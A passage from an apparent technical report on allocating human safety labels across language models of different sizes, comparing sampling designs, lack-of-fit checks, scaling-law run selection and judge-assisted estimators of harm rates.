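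Azriel then derives the best sampling density for a weighted line. When the noise variance is no larger than the mean squared departure, the best design is leverage sampling, with density proportional to $1 + 3x^2$ on the range from −1 to 1. As the noise grows, the density flattens towards one proportional to $\sqrt{1 + 3x^2}$. In a simulation with 50 observations, a quadratic trend, and equal noise variance and mean squared departure, his design had 14% less error than uniform sampling.

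Yes-or-no labels are much noisier than that. In the running example, the constant noise variance of 0.0736 is 67 times the mean squared departure of the jump. The square-root rule then gives 131 labels to each end model, and 102, 81 and 72 to the models progressively closer to the centre. This allocation lowers the average variance of the fitted rates by only 5% compared with the even design. Azriel is right that an even design isn't optimal, but the loss from using one is small here.

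Weighting increases the slope's variance because it gives the most weight to outputs from the models with the fewest labels. With the earlier leverage allocation of 162.5 labels at each end and 50 in the middle, weighting the models equally raises the variance by 9%, though it remains below the even design's. The increase is larger when the allocation is more uneven.

Weighting cannot correct a design that labels only the extremes. The five middle models have no chance of selection, so they have no labels to weight, and their weights would be one divided by zero. In the jump example, the line passes through both measured rates whatever their weights, so the slope stays at 2.00 instead of the pool's 1.29. IBOSS has the same limitation because it selects each output with probability one or zero.

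### A compromise for the 700 labels

The team could put 225 labels on each end model and 50 on each of the other five. The sum of squared codes is then

$$450 \times 9 + 50 \times (4+1+0+1+4) = 4{,}550$$

compared with 6,300 for the extreme-point design. With constant noise, the compromise therefore keeps 72% of the slope's precision (one over its variance), and its 700 labels are worth 506 at the ends. The standard error is 0.40 percentage points per step, between 0.34 for the extreme-point design and 0.51 for the even one.

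In exchange, the compromise greatly reduces worst-case bias. It scores 1.6 on Wiens's scale, where the even design scores 1 and the extreme-point design scores 3.5. Huber's bowl-shaped design does only slightly better, scoring 1.5 with the same slope precision. It uses 204 labels at each end, 100 one step in from each end, 38 two steps in and 16 in the middle.

This table shows roughly how far a fitted harm rate is from the true one, in percentage points, measured by the square root of Box and Draper's integrated mean squared error. It covers the running example's original trend and the three alternatives, with 700 labels, an ordinary fit and each model's own noise.

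| True trend | Extreme-point | 225/50 | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Gentle curve | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Jump | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| U-shape | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

No design makes a straight line fit a jump or a U-shape well. Labels on the middle models are more useful for detecting that the line is wrong.

If the trend is a line from 2% to 14%, 50 labels on the second-largest model should include about 6 harmful outputs, compared with about 1 if the trend is a jump. If the team questions the line whenever it finds two or fewer, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time when the trend is straight and catch a jump 92% of the time. These figures are slightly optimistic because they treat the line's prediction as exact. The other middle models add evidence, since all five together should produce 20 harmful outputs under the line and 5 under the jump.

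With constant noise, a general test for lack of fit is also about as powerful under the compromise as under the even design for all three curved trends. The even design still has the better guarantee. Wiens reports that a uniform design maximizes the test's power against the departure from the model that is hardest to detect, and a departure could be largest where the compromise has only 50 labels.

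The compromise may estimate the slope as precisely as the extreme-point design if models of the same size differ. With a standard deviation of 2 points between models, the slope's standard error is 0.58 under both designs, because the compromise averages over more models.

An older and simpler compromise uses only three models. Wiens describes designs by Stigler and Studden that estimate a line precisely while keeping a chosen share of the best possible precision for a squared term. To keep half of the squared term's precision, the team would put 299 labels on each end model and 102 on the middle one, which retains 85% of the slope's precision. This is a good choice for a team worried about smooth curves, but the team couldn't use these labels to distinguish a curve from a jump. For other combinations of aims, the R package *MOODE* (2024) can search for designs using criteria for precision,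 lack of fit and bias.

#### Making every model count equally

An ordinary fit to the compromise gives each end model 4.5 times the weight of a middle one. For the jump, its slope would average 1.78 points per step, which is closer to the extreme-point design's 2.00 than to the pool's 1.29. To estimate the pool's line, the team gives each label a weight of one over the number of labels on its model, 1/225 or 1/50. This is the same as fitting a line to the seven measured rates:

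$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{28}\sum_j x_j \hat{p}_j$$

where $\hat{p}_j$ is the measured harm rate of model $j$.

With constant noise, the reweighted slope has a standard error of 0.51, the same as the even design's, so reweighting loses all the precision the compromise had gained. The next table uses each model's own noise. For the jump, it gives the total error against the pool's slope, including bias.

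| Design and fit | Straight line, standard error | Jump, total error |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-point | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| 225/50, ordinary fit | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 225/50, reweighted | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Even | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The reweighted compromise beats the even design on the jump because it gives the largest model, which is also the noisiest, 225 labels instead of 100.

If noise is constant, a team that plans to reweight regardless of its results will get the most precise slope by allocating labels in proportion to each model's distance from the centre. That means about 175, 117, 58 and 0 labels per model, going from the ends to the centre, and gives a standard error of 0.44. The 225/50 design suits a team that expects a straight line but wants the option of reweighting if the trend looks curved.

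Computing both slopes requires no extra labels. If the trend is straight, the two slopes have the same average, so a gap too large for chance is another sign that the trend isn't straight. The difference between the smallest and largest models doesn't depend on the weights. Its standard error is 2.5 points under the compromise design, compared with 2.0 under the extreme-point design and 3.7 under the even one.

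### Labelling in two stages

The team doesn't have to commit all 700 labels at once. Among Box and Draper's requirements for a good design was that it should be a nucleus for a larger one, in case the first fitted form proves inadequate. A two-stage procedure for the running example could go as follows:

1. Label 50 outputs from each of the seven models, 350 in all.
2. Fit a line and test it for lack of fit.
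3. If the line passes, put the remaining 350 labels on the two end models, 175 each.
4. If it fails, place the remaining labels where the measured rates suggest that the trend changes.
5. Test the fit again with all 700 labels.

If the team starts with equal labels on every model and the line passes the check, the team ends up with 225 labels on each end model and 50 on each of the others, which is the same allocation as the compromise.

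When a straight line doesn't fit the rates, the best use of the remaining labels depends on the pattern. If the rates look flat up to the second-largest model and then jump, 175 more labels on each of the two largest models would reduce the standard error of the difference between them from 5.3 points to 2.5. If the rates curve smoothly, the team can spread the labels evenly and add a squared term. If one model's rate doesn't fit the pattern of the models closest to it in size, adding another model of similar size would help more than adding labels.

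The second test is necessary because the pilot is small. With 50 labels per model, a general test at the 5% level would detect the jump only about 40% of the time. A test that allows for each model's own noise would detect it 80% to 90% of the time with the full 225/50 allocation.

The team should write down the test and the rule for placing labels before it sees the pilot results. Otherwise it may be tempted to excuse a poor fit because a straight line is easier to report. Even with a fixed rule, the usual confidence interval for the slope can be somewhat too narrow, because it does not account for the team reporting a slope only when the line passes. If the line passes the first test and fails the second, the team can drop the slope and report the seven harm rates. The rates for the smallest and largest models will be the best measured for their level of noise.

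## How have extreme and random selection compared in tests?

Selecting extreme values has done much better than random sampling in some tests and much worse in others. The results depend mainly on how far the covariates' values extend and on whether the true relationship makes the estimated slope change with the rows labeled. In October 2026, Kong and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, which covered random sampling, leverage sampling, IBOSS (which labels the extremes of each covariate in turn), LowCon (which spreads labels over the range) and their own method, ELOS. Other researchers have compared ways of choosing training runs for AI scaling laws.

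### Selecting outputs to predict the whole pool

ELOS stands for Expected Loss Optimal Selection. It scores a selection by how well a regression fitted to the labelled outputs would predict the responses of the whole pool. If the pool has $n$ outputs, the regression has $d$ coefficients and the linear model is correct, the expected sum of squared prediction errors is

$$\sigma^2\left(n - 2d + \Psi\right), \qquad \Psi = \text{tr}\left[X^\top X\,(X^\top \Delta X)^{-1}\right]$$

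As before, $\Delta$ marks the rows that receive labels. Only $\Psi$ depends on the selection. It is the sum of the variances of the fitted values over every output in the pool, in units of $\sigma^2$, so minimizing it is ordinary V-optimality with the pool as the set of points to predict.

The new theorem covers the case where the linear model is wrong. Kong and colleagues add a departure $f$ with no linear part and a mean square of $\tau^2$. A departure is a list of $n$ gaps, one for each output, so they treat it as a direction in a space of $n-d$ dimensions and average the expected loss over all directions equally. The average is

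$$\left(\sigma^2 + \frac{\tau^2 n}{n-d}\right)\left(n - 2d + \Psi\right)$$

Misspecification changes only the factor in front, so the V-optimal selection is still best, and the team can find it without knowing $\sigma$ or $\tau$.

This protects a team less than it seems to, because averaging over all directions gives almost no weight to curves and jumps in the trend. A departure in a random direction gives every output its own unrelated gap, even when two outputs have identical covariates, just as labelling noise does. Suppose each of the seven models in the running example has 10,000 outputs in the pool. Of the 69,998 independent directions, only five change the shape of the trend, because seven harm rates can depart from a line in five independent ways. The rest are differences between outputs of the same model.

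When scale is the only covariate, ELOS picks the extreme-point design, because putting half the labels at each end is V-optimal for the seven models. Averaging over only the five directions that change the trend would change the choice. With 700 labels and constant noise, the even design would then predict the harm rates better whenever the root mean square departure from the line exceeded about 1 percentage point. The jump from 2% to 14% at the largest model gives a departure of 3.3 points.

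Kong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee holds on average, not for every departure. They suggest that a small pilot sample of responses could help find a better model before the main selection.

### Simulated pools

Finding the exact best subset is too hard, so ELOS starts from the IBOSS selection and repeatedly swaps its least useful rows for more useful ones. With a million candidates, this took about a second on a laptop.

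In the main simulations, Kong and colleagues generated pools with 15 covariates and repeated each test 100 times. They measured how much larger the squared prediction error was than with a regression fitted to every response in the pool. An error of 0.220 on this measure means 22% larger. These are the errors with 100 labels from a million candidates and no departure from the linear model:

| Method | Heavy-tailed covariates | Normal covariates |
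|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.220 | 0.191 |
| Leverage sampling | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| LowCon | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| IBOSS | 0.017 | 0.113 |
| ELOS | 0.013 | 0.069 |

With heavy-tailed covariates, 100 labels chosen by IBOSS were about as good as 1,000 random ones. The advantage was much smaller with normal covariates. The standard variance formula for random samples implies that 100 IBOSS labels were about as good as 160 random labels, and 100 ELOS labels were about as good as 250.

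A larger pool helped when the tails were heavy, in line with the theory behind IBOSS. The error of ELOS fell from 0.018 with 100,000 candidates to 0.013 with a million.

In the table, ELOS reduced the error by 94% compared with random sampling when the covariates had heavy tails, and by 64% when they were normal. Model scale has no tails, and in the running example the extreme-point design reduces the error by only 28% compared with the even design.

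#### A departure that behaves like noise

Kong and colleagues then made the linear model wrong by adding a multiple of

$$\sin\left(\sum_j x_j^2\right)$$

to each response. The ranking of the methods hardly changed, which they describe as stable performance across the sizes of departure they examined.

This departure is a very mild test of robustness at any size. With normal covariates, the sum of squares averages 150 and has a standard deviation of about 116, while the sine completes a cycle every 6.3 units. Rows with similar covariates can therefore have completely different departures, which act like noise in a linear regression. At its largest, the departure had about 12 times the variance of the actual noise, yet random sampling's relative error was 0.189, compared with 0.191 without the departure. The prediction errors grew greatly, but by the same factor for the subset and the full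 data.

The results of these simulations match the theorem, which treats misspecification as extra noise. They give a team little information about a harm rate that bends or jumps with scale.

### Sensor readings and songs

The same study includes two real datasets. One has about 4.2 million readings from chemical sensors exposed to gas mixtures, and the task is to predict the last sensor's reading from 14 covariates. The other has 515,345 songs, and the task is to predict the year of release from 90 acoustic features. The table gives the errors on the same relative measure. Kong and colleagues left out LowCon at the larger sizes because it took too long to run.

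| Method | Sensors, 1,000 labels | Sensors, 5,000 labels | Songs, 1,000 labels | Songs, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.016 | 0.0029 | 0.120 | 0.0094 |
| Leverage sampling | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.097 | 0.0093 |
| LowCon | 0.022 | – | 0.136 | – |
| IBOSS | 0.052 | 0.0098 | 0.012 | 0.0017 |
| ELOS | 0.007 | 0.0017 | 0.008 | 0.0015 |

IBOSS had more than three times the error of random sampling on the sensor data and a tenth of its error on the song data. Misspecification can't explain the sensor result, which Kong and colleagues present as a sign that ELOS is more robust. Real sensors probably don't respond linearly, but the test combined real covariates with simulated responses that follow the linear model by construction. To create these responses, Kong and colleagues fitted a regression to the full data, drew from its residuals at random with replacement, and added the draws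 to the fitted values.

The IBOSS error on the sensor data must therefore come from variance. The error also fell to about a fifth when the number of labels rose fivefold, as variance would, whereas the error in the earlier test on diamond prices did not follow this pattern.

A likely cause of the high variance is correlation between the sensors, which IBOSS ignores. If all the sensors react to the same gas, extreme readings on one will often be extreme on the others too, so the selected rows contain little information about how the sensors differ. ELOS accounts for these correlations when it swaps rows. The problem can't arise when model scale is the only covariate, so the sensor result doesn't count against extreme-point designs for a simple trend. With several correlated covariates, it is worth checking the variance formula before using IBOSS.

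Kong and colleagues say that shuffling the residuals may understate some kinds of misspecification. They defend it because it avoids choosing one arbitrary departure from the model, and they argue that the residuals still carry some of the real data's structure. Shuffling keeps the residuals' sizes but breaks their connection to the covariates, and that connection is what biases a slope.

They also tried a version that selects points in sequence. On the sensor data with 1,000 labels, its error was 0.0155, about the same as random sampling and twice that of ordinary ELOS. A team that has to accept or reject each output as it arrives may therefore lose the whole advantage over random sampling.

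### A threshold that more labels cannot fix

Kong and colleagues ran another experiment that more closely resembles a jump in harm. They again used heavy-tailed covariates and tried four kinds of departure, with 20 repetitions each. In the threshold case, the response rises by 3 when the first covariate exceeds 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the errors of ELOS with a pool of 100,000.

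| Departure | 100 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillating (the sine) | 0.012 | 0.0025 |
| Rising smoothly with distance from the centre | 0.020 | 0.0032 |
| Interaction between two covariates | 0.019 | 0.0026 |
| Threshold | 0.385 | 0.271 |

Using ten times as many labels reduced the error by 78% to 86% for the first three departures but by only 30% for the threshold. Variance was therefore not the main problem for the threshold, or its error would have fallen about as much as the others.

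The first three departures are easy cases because each keeps the same value when every covariate changes sign. Like the U-shaped trend, they move the fitted line up or down without tilting it. The smooth departure is even easier, because it is nearly constant over most of the pool and the intercept absorbs it. Only the fourth departure, the threshold, can tilt the line.

The threshold error probably comes from the same effect that made the slope of a jump depend on which models a team labels. Over the whole pool, the step of 3 adds about 0.26 to the slope of the first covariate. Among extreme rows, the same rise is spread over a much longer distance, so it adds less to the slope. A larger pool contains rows that are farther out, so the error should grow with pool size. With 1,000 labels, it rose from 0.271 to 0.387 when the pool grew from 100,000 to a million.

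Kong and colleagues didn't include random sampling in this experiment. They compared ELOS only with a coreset method, which builds a small weighted sample that imitates the full data. With the threshold, the coreset method had much lower errors than ELOS, 0.138 with 100 labels and 0.085 with 1,000, but it uses every response to choose its sample, so a team short of labels couldn't use it. A rough calculation for the same set-up suggests that random sampling would have an error of about 0.03 with 1,000 labels, about a tenth of ELOS's. If so, adding a single threshold changes ELOS from much more accurate than random sampling to much less accurate.

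### Choosing training runs for scaling laws

Researchers who study AI scaling laws face a similar choice. A scaling law is a formula that predicts a result, such as training loss, from quantities such as model size and the amount of training data. Developers have to train many models to fit one, so choosing the right runs can save a lot of money.

In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared methods for choosing which runs to use on eight tasks, which had 65 formulas in total. They took runs that other researchers had already completed, hid the results, and revealed each one only when a method spent part of its budget on it. The aim was to predict the results of larger, more expensive runs that the methods could not select.

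Scaling laws are usually nonlinear, so the best design depends on the unknown coefficients, as it does in logistic regression. The D-optimal and V-optimal methods in this test start with a few of the runs that need the least compute, fit the formula, choose the next run as if the fit were correct, and refit. The V-optimal method minimizes the variance of predictions for the larger runs.

Several quite different fits may match the early runs equally well, so Li and colleagues' own method, SL², keeps all of them and chooses the run that should most reduce the total uncertainty about the larger runs. This total includes both the uncertainty within each fit and the disagreement between fits.

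They scored the predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average result of the larger runs. They counted anything below −1 as −1. Averaging their scores over the eight tasks gives:

| Method | Smallest budget | Middle budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Cheapest runs first | −0.51 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| D-optimal | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
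| V-optimal | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| SL² | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.79 |

For six tasks, the budgets were 1%, 5% and 10% of the cost of all available runs. For the other two, whose runs had more similar costs, the budgets were 20%, 35% and 50%.

The large gap between random and V-optimal selection is good evidence that design theory can help with real AI data. The gap between D-optimal and V-optimal selection is also informative, because D-optimal selection is designed to estimate every coefficient well, and a developer who wants a forecast doesn't need good estimates of coefficients that hardly affect the larger runs. SL² did only slightly better than V-optimal selection on average, but matched or beat it on every task at the largest budget.

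#### Adjusting for cost

The comparison with random sampling is not quite even, because the three design-based methods account for cost and the random method doesn't. The design-based methods divide each run's expected benefit by its cost raised to the power 0.4, so a run that costs 100 times as much needs about six times the expected benefit to score the same. Li and colleagues also tested a random method that favoured low-cost runs. It too averaged 0.34 at the largest budget, so a simple preference for low-cost runs doesn't explain the design-based methods' advantage.

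The adjustment matters most when the budget is small. Removing it lowered SL²'s average from 0.27 to −0.35 at the smallest budget, because too much of the money went to expensive runs. At the largest budget, the average fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

Human labels cost about the same whichever model wrote the output, so a safety team would not need the cost adjustment. The most comparable task in this respect varied the mix of training data and gave every run the same cost. With half of the runs, random selection scored 0.70, D-optimal 0.88, and V-optimal and SL² both 0.95.

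#### When the formula is wrong

Fitting the formulas to all the available runs gave an average score of 0.71, lower than V-optimal selection achieved with fewer runs at its largest budget. Li and colleagues explain that when a formula is wrong, runs far from the target can make the fit less accurate there. Using only the more expensive half of the runs gave 0.61 and using only the cheaper half gave 0.32, so being close to the target helps but doesn't explain all of V-optimal selection's advantage.

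Which fit is better depends on which models a safety team wants to predict, as with the jump in harm, so the team shouldn't conclude that fewer labels are better.

Li and colleagues warn that SL² may be unreliable if a trend changes abruptly outside the range of the early runs and the formula doesn't allow for the change. They also left out a task on U-shaped scaling because the formulas fitted badly even with all the data. That is reasonable for a study of run selection, but the benchmark therefore excludes one of the trend shapes most likely to mislead a safety team.

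Some of the remaining formulas also fail when fitted to every run. Of the ten for learning rate and batch size, one scores −0.99 in that case and another −0.88. A low average can therefore result from a poor formula as well as a poor selection.

### Choosing which models to test

In an earlier study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used V-optimality to choose whole models. They wanted to study scaling without training any models, so they collected benchmark scores for 77 public models from 21 families and condensed the scores into a few measures of general capability. They then used these measures, instead of model size, to predict performance on other tasks.

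Testing every public model on a new task is expensive, so they looked for a smaller set that would give nearly the same predictions. Their criterion has the same formula as $\Psi$, with capability measures as the covariates and models as the rows. They kept or dropped whole model families, so there were few enough combinations to check them all.

A set of 12 models chosen this way from 47 preserved overall accuracy in predicting scores on school mathematics problems. Random subsets did clearly worse. The 12 recommended models came from the Llama-2, Llama-3, DeepSeek-Coder and Falcon families and ranged from 1 billion to 180 billion parameters.

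This is evidence for choosing models by design, but not for dropping the middle-sized ones. Ruan and colleagues kept families whole, so their selection includes models such as Falcon 7B and 40B as well as the family's smallest and largest. They also predicted capabilities, which closely follow general benchmark scores. Harm rates may depend much more on each developer's safety training, so a set of models that represents capabilities well could still be a poor sample for safety.

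### Dividing runs between scales

Training results for small models contain a kind of error that human labels don't. A model's loss depends on settings such as the learning rate, so a researcher who hasn't found good settings will record a loss that is too high. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters and found that the smallest were the most sensitive to these settings. They could fit a reliable scaling law with 256 combinations of settings per size, but not with 16.

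They then sketch how to divide a compute budget between model sizes to get the best forecast for a larger model. The division depends on how much an error at each size would change the forecast and how quickly more runs would reduce that error. Small models take little compute, so a researcher can run many of them. One run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million or 65,536 runs with 4 million.

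Sizes near the middle of the range matter least in this scheme. The running example shows why. If a team fits a line to seven measured harm rates and extends it to the next model, each rate enters the forecast with a weight of

$$\frac{1 + x_j}{7}$$

The largest model, with code 3, has a weight of 4/7, and the smallest has a weight of −2/7. The model with code −1 has a weight of zero, so an error in its measured rate wouldn't affect the forecast. Labels on that model would still help test whether a line fits.

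Lourie and colleagues derive an allocation from this reasoning but leave testing it to future work. When they compared two model architectures, they used three widely separated sizes, fitting each law to the smaller two and checking it on the largest. This is a sensible version of an extreme-point design because it reserves some of the budget for testing the fitted trend.

They are also cautious about forecasts. Laws fitted to separate sets of runs agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it. Even the predicted winner between the two architectures at very large scale depended on whether they assumed that both approach the same minimum loss.

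#### Choosing runs one at a time

In an example from *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs*, Jha, Onuţu and colleagues (2026) show that one set of four observations gives nearly the same scaling law as all 14, while another set of four gives a clearly different one. By choosing runs in sequence, starting with those that needed little compute, they came close to the law from a complete grid of runs with 10 to 100 times less compute. For the most distant forecasts, however, they compare their results with the law fitted to the grid rather than with real models, so this check can't show whether the law has the wrong shape.

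Stopping unpromising runs early also saves computing power. In *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning*, Schram, Hiller and colleagues (2026) report savings of up to 98.7% compared with training every model fully. This works because the scaling law they fit follows the lowest loss at each level of computing power, so poor runs don't affect it.

The same method would bias a safety trend. Suppose a team labels a first batch of outputs from every model and then stops labelling the models with few harmful outputs. Some of those models will have had few by chance, and the team will never collect the labels that would correct this. On average, it will underestimate the harm rates of the models it stopped labelling.

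### What a test on human safety labels would need

None of these studies tests its selection method on human judgements of harm. The variance formula applies to such labels as to any other response, so there is little doubt about the precision of an extreme-point design on a straight trend. How the designs compare on real safety trends depends on the shapes of those trends, which can't be inferred from tests on sensors, songs and training losses.

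Kong and colleagues' measure, the error above the full-data fit, can be applied to the fitted rates of all seven models in the running example. With 700 labels and a straight trend, this error would be 0.0028 for the even design and 0.0020 for the extreme-point design. With a jump at the largest model, it would be 0.0035 for the even design and 0.062 for the extreme-point design. Choosing the extreme-point design could therefore increase this error far more than it could reduce it.

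Each observation in a scaling-law study also adds more than a human label does. A training run yields a new model, whose loss has little sampling noise because it is usually averaged over a great deal of text. A human label is a noisy yes or no about a model the team already has. Choosing training runs well can therefore reduce the effect of scatter between models, which adding labels on the same models can't do.

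A team could compare the two designs directly by collecting 1,000 human labels on each of seven models from one family. It would then repeatedly draw 700 of the 7,000 labels under each design and compare the resulting slopes with the slope from the full set. At the prices quoted earlier, the labels would cost about $580 from crowd workers or $29,000 from doctors.

With this many labels, a large departure from a straight line would be easy to detect. With the jump, the two designs' slopes would differ by 0.71 percentage points per step, or about eight standard errors. With the gentle curve, they would differ by about half a standard error, and the test would probably not detect the curve.

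A smaller version of the test could use Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming data, in which people rated attacks on models of three sizes. With three sizes, sampling only the extremes could save at most about a third of the labels. The attackers also wrote their own prompts, so the prompts differed between models.

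## Can an automated judge save labels without assuming a linear trend?

In every design so far, the team sets how many labels each model gets and then draws that model's outputs at random. A team with an automated judge can also use it to choose which of a model's outputs humans label. The team then estimates each model's harm rate from those labels, correcting for how it chose the outputs, and fits a trend to the estimates. This saves labels within each model, whatever the shape of the trend, but the team needs human labels for every model in the trend.

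### Why flagged outputs give the wrong harm rate

Suppose a judge flags 10% of a model's outputs. People would call 60% of the flagged outputs harmful and 2% of the unflagged ones. The model's harm rate is then

$$0.10 \times 60\% + 0.90 \times 2\% = 7.8\%$$

A team that labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs and averages all the labels will estimate a rate of about 31%, four times the true rate, because flagged outputs are a tenth of the pool but half of the sample. To correct this, the team averages the labels within each group, then weights the flagged average by 0.10 and the unflagged average by 0.90. It knows these weights exactly because the judge has scored every output.

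Researchers often collect balanced samples like this to check a judge. For *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), people labelled 100 responses that the judges had called harmful and 100 that they had called harmless in each language, and agreed with about 94% of the verdicts. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) oversampled unsafe responses in its human check of 185. Both samples are reasonable for testing a judge, but their raw averages are almost useless for estimating harm rates. In a half-and-half sample, about half the labels will be "harmful" however safe the model is. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) corrects for this in its human check by weighting refusals by 0.945 and substantive responses by 0.055, their shares of the pool.

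Unweighted averages can also hide a trend. Suppose the judge flags 20% of a larger model's outputs, and people would again call 60% of flagged outputs and 2% of unflagged outputs harmful. The larger model's harm rate is 13.6%, compared with 7.8% for the smaller one, but labeling equal numbers of flagged and unflagged outputs and taking an unweighted average would give an estimate of about 31% for both models.

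Labelling outputs from only the largest and smallest models is also very uneven, but it doesn't cause this problem. The regression includes scale, and the labelled outputs at each scale are still a random sample of that model's outputs. In general, selecting on a covariate is harmless if a correct regression includes it, but if the regression leaves it out, the team needs weights to avoid bias. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) applies the same correction to a broader class of estimates.

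Adding the judge's flag to the regression would remove the bias, but the coefficient for scale would then measure how harm changes with scale among outputs with the same flag, rather than across all outputs. For the two models above, that coefficient would be zero even though the larger model is much more harmful.

### Dividing the labels within a model

Let $q$ be the share of outputs that the judge flags, and let $p_f$ and $p_u$ be the harm rates of the flagged and unflagged outputs. With $n_f$ and $n_u$ labels in the two groups, the weighted estimate has variance

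$$\frac{q^2\,p_f(1-p_f)}{n_f} + \frac{(1-q)^2\,p_u(1-p_u)}{n_u}$$

For a fixed total, this is smallest when one more label would reduce the variance equally in either group. That happens when

$$\frac{n_f}{n_u} = \frac{q\sqrt{p_f(1-p_f)}}{(1-q)\sqrt{p_u(1-p_u)}} = \frac{0.049}{0.126}$$

This is Neyman allocation again, but each group's size now matters as well as its noise. About 28% of the labels go to flagged outputs.

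| How the team chooses 100 labels | Flagged / unflagged | Standard error, percentage points | Random labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, plain average | about 10 / 90 | 2.68 | 100 |
| In proportion to group size | 10 / 90 | 2.04 | 173 |
| Equal numbers, weighted | 50 / 50 | 1.91 | 197 |
| Neyman allocation, weighted | 28 / 72 | 1.75 | 235 |

Neyman allocation therefore needs 2.35 times fewer labels than random sampling. Even the equal split does well once the team weights it.

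The saving depends on two properties of the judge. Let $c$ be the share of harmful outputs that it flags (its catch rate) and $a$ the share of harmless outputs that it flags (its false-alarm rate). Substituting these into the variance shows that each label chosen by Neyman allocation is worth

$$\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{ca} + \sqrt{(1-c)(1-a)}\right)^2}$$

random labels. In the example $c$ is 77% and $a$ is 4.3%. The model's harm rate has dropped out of the formula, so the same judge saves as much on a 2% model as on a 14% one. The best split is also 28 to 72 for both.

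For the 2% model, 100 labels split this way would cover about 8 harmful outputs on average, compared with 2 in a random sample. But there is a 70% chance that none of the 72 unflagged outputs in the sample is harmful. In that case, the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate among all unflagged outputs, which make up 94% of the pool, would still be 4.1%. The result would therefore be weak evidence that the judge catches every harmful output.

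A second automated judge may miss the same harmful responses as the first. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, human labelers found ten harmful responses that a judge had confidently passed. Two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each caught only one of the ten, the same one.

Neyman allocation also requires a guess at how often the judge is wrong. If the team believed that 1 in 10,000 unflagged outputs was harmful when the true figure is 1 in 50, it would put 84% of its labels on flagged outputs and need 46% more labels than with random sampling. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) guards against such mistakes by mixing judge-guided and uniform sampling. In this example, an equal mixture would need about half as many labels as random sampling, even with the bad guess.

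### Correcting the judge with random labels

Prediction-powered inference leaves the choice of outputs to chance and uses the judge only in the estimate. The judge scores $N$ outputs, people label a separate random sample of $n$, and the labels measure the judge's average error. With $g$ for the judge's verdict and $y$ for the human label, the estimated harm rate is

$$\hat{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (y_j - g_j)$$

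In the example, the judge flags 10% of outputs. Based on the human labels, this is 2.2 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 7.8%. The estimate is unbiased no matter how poor the judge is, but a poor judge makes it noisy. Here each label gives only as much information as 1.25 labels from random sampling alone.

A tuned version does better by giving the judge less influence. It starts from the average human label and adds $\lambda$ times the difference between the judge's average verdict on the pool and on the labelled sample. The best $\lambda$ in the example is 0.58, and each label is then worth 1.73 random ones. With a large pool, the tuned version's gain is

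$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that no unbiased method can beat this for yes-or-no verdicts and randomly chosen labels, unless the method also models how the verdicts depend on the prompt. The paper also shows that $\rho^2$ is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, so correcting the judge then saves at most half the labels.

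When this theorem is applied to safety, the model's "accuracy" is its share of harmless outputs, and the judge's accuracy is how often it agrees with people. The limit therefore applies whenever the judge's error rate is at least as high as the model's harm rate. When harm is rare, the limit can apply even to a judge that makes few errors, such as one that is wrong on 3% of outputs when the model's harm rate is 2%.

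With the judge from the example, each label is worth this many random ones:

| Model's harm rate | Judge's error rate | Random labels, tuned correction | Neyman allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.7% | 1.23 | 2.35 |
| 7.8% | 5.8% | 1.73 | 2.35 |
| 14% | 7.0% | 2.05 | 2.35 |

A judge that often agrees with people won't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. For the model with a 2% harm rate, a judge that never flags anything agrees with people on 98% of outputs, but its verdicts are useless for estimating that rate.

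In practice, the savings have mostly been below the limit. When Dorner and his coauthors tested judges on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged a much weaker one. In earlier studies they review, the correction rarely increased the effective number of labels by more than 50%.

The limit covers random labelling, so a team can sometimes beat it by choosing which outputs to label. Suppose a judge flags 10% of outputs, half of the flagged outputs are harmful, and only 1 in 1,000 unflagged ones is. The judge then makes exactly as many errors as there are harmful outputs, so the limit applies. Correction with random labels gives a factor of 1.9, but Neyman allocation gives nearly 8, because almost all the uncertainty is about the flagged outputs. Dorner and his coauthors note this exception, but in their own tests at the frontier,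 dividing the outputs into groups first rarely changed the results much.

### Active statistical inference

Most judges can give a probability of harm instead of a simple flag. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use such probabilities both to choose the labels and to correct the estimate. Each output has its own chance $\pi_i$ of going to a human, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

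$$\hat{h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i + (y_i - g_i)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

and its variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(y) + E\left[(y-g)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]\right)$$

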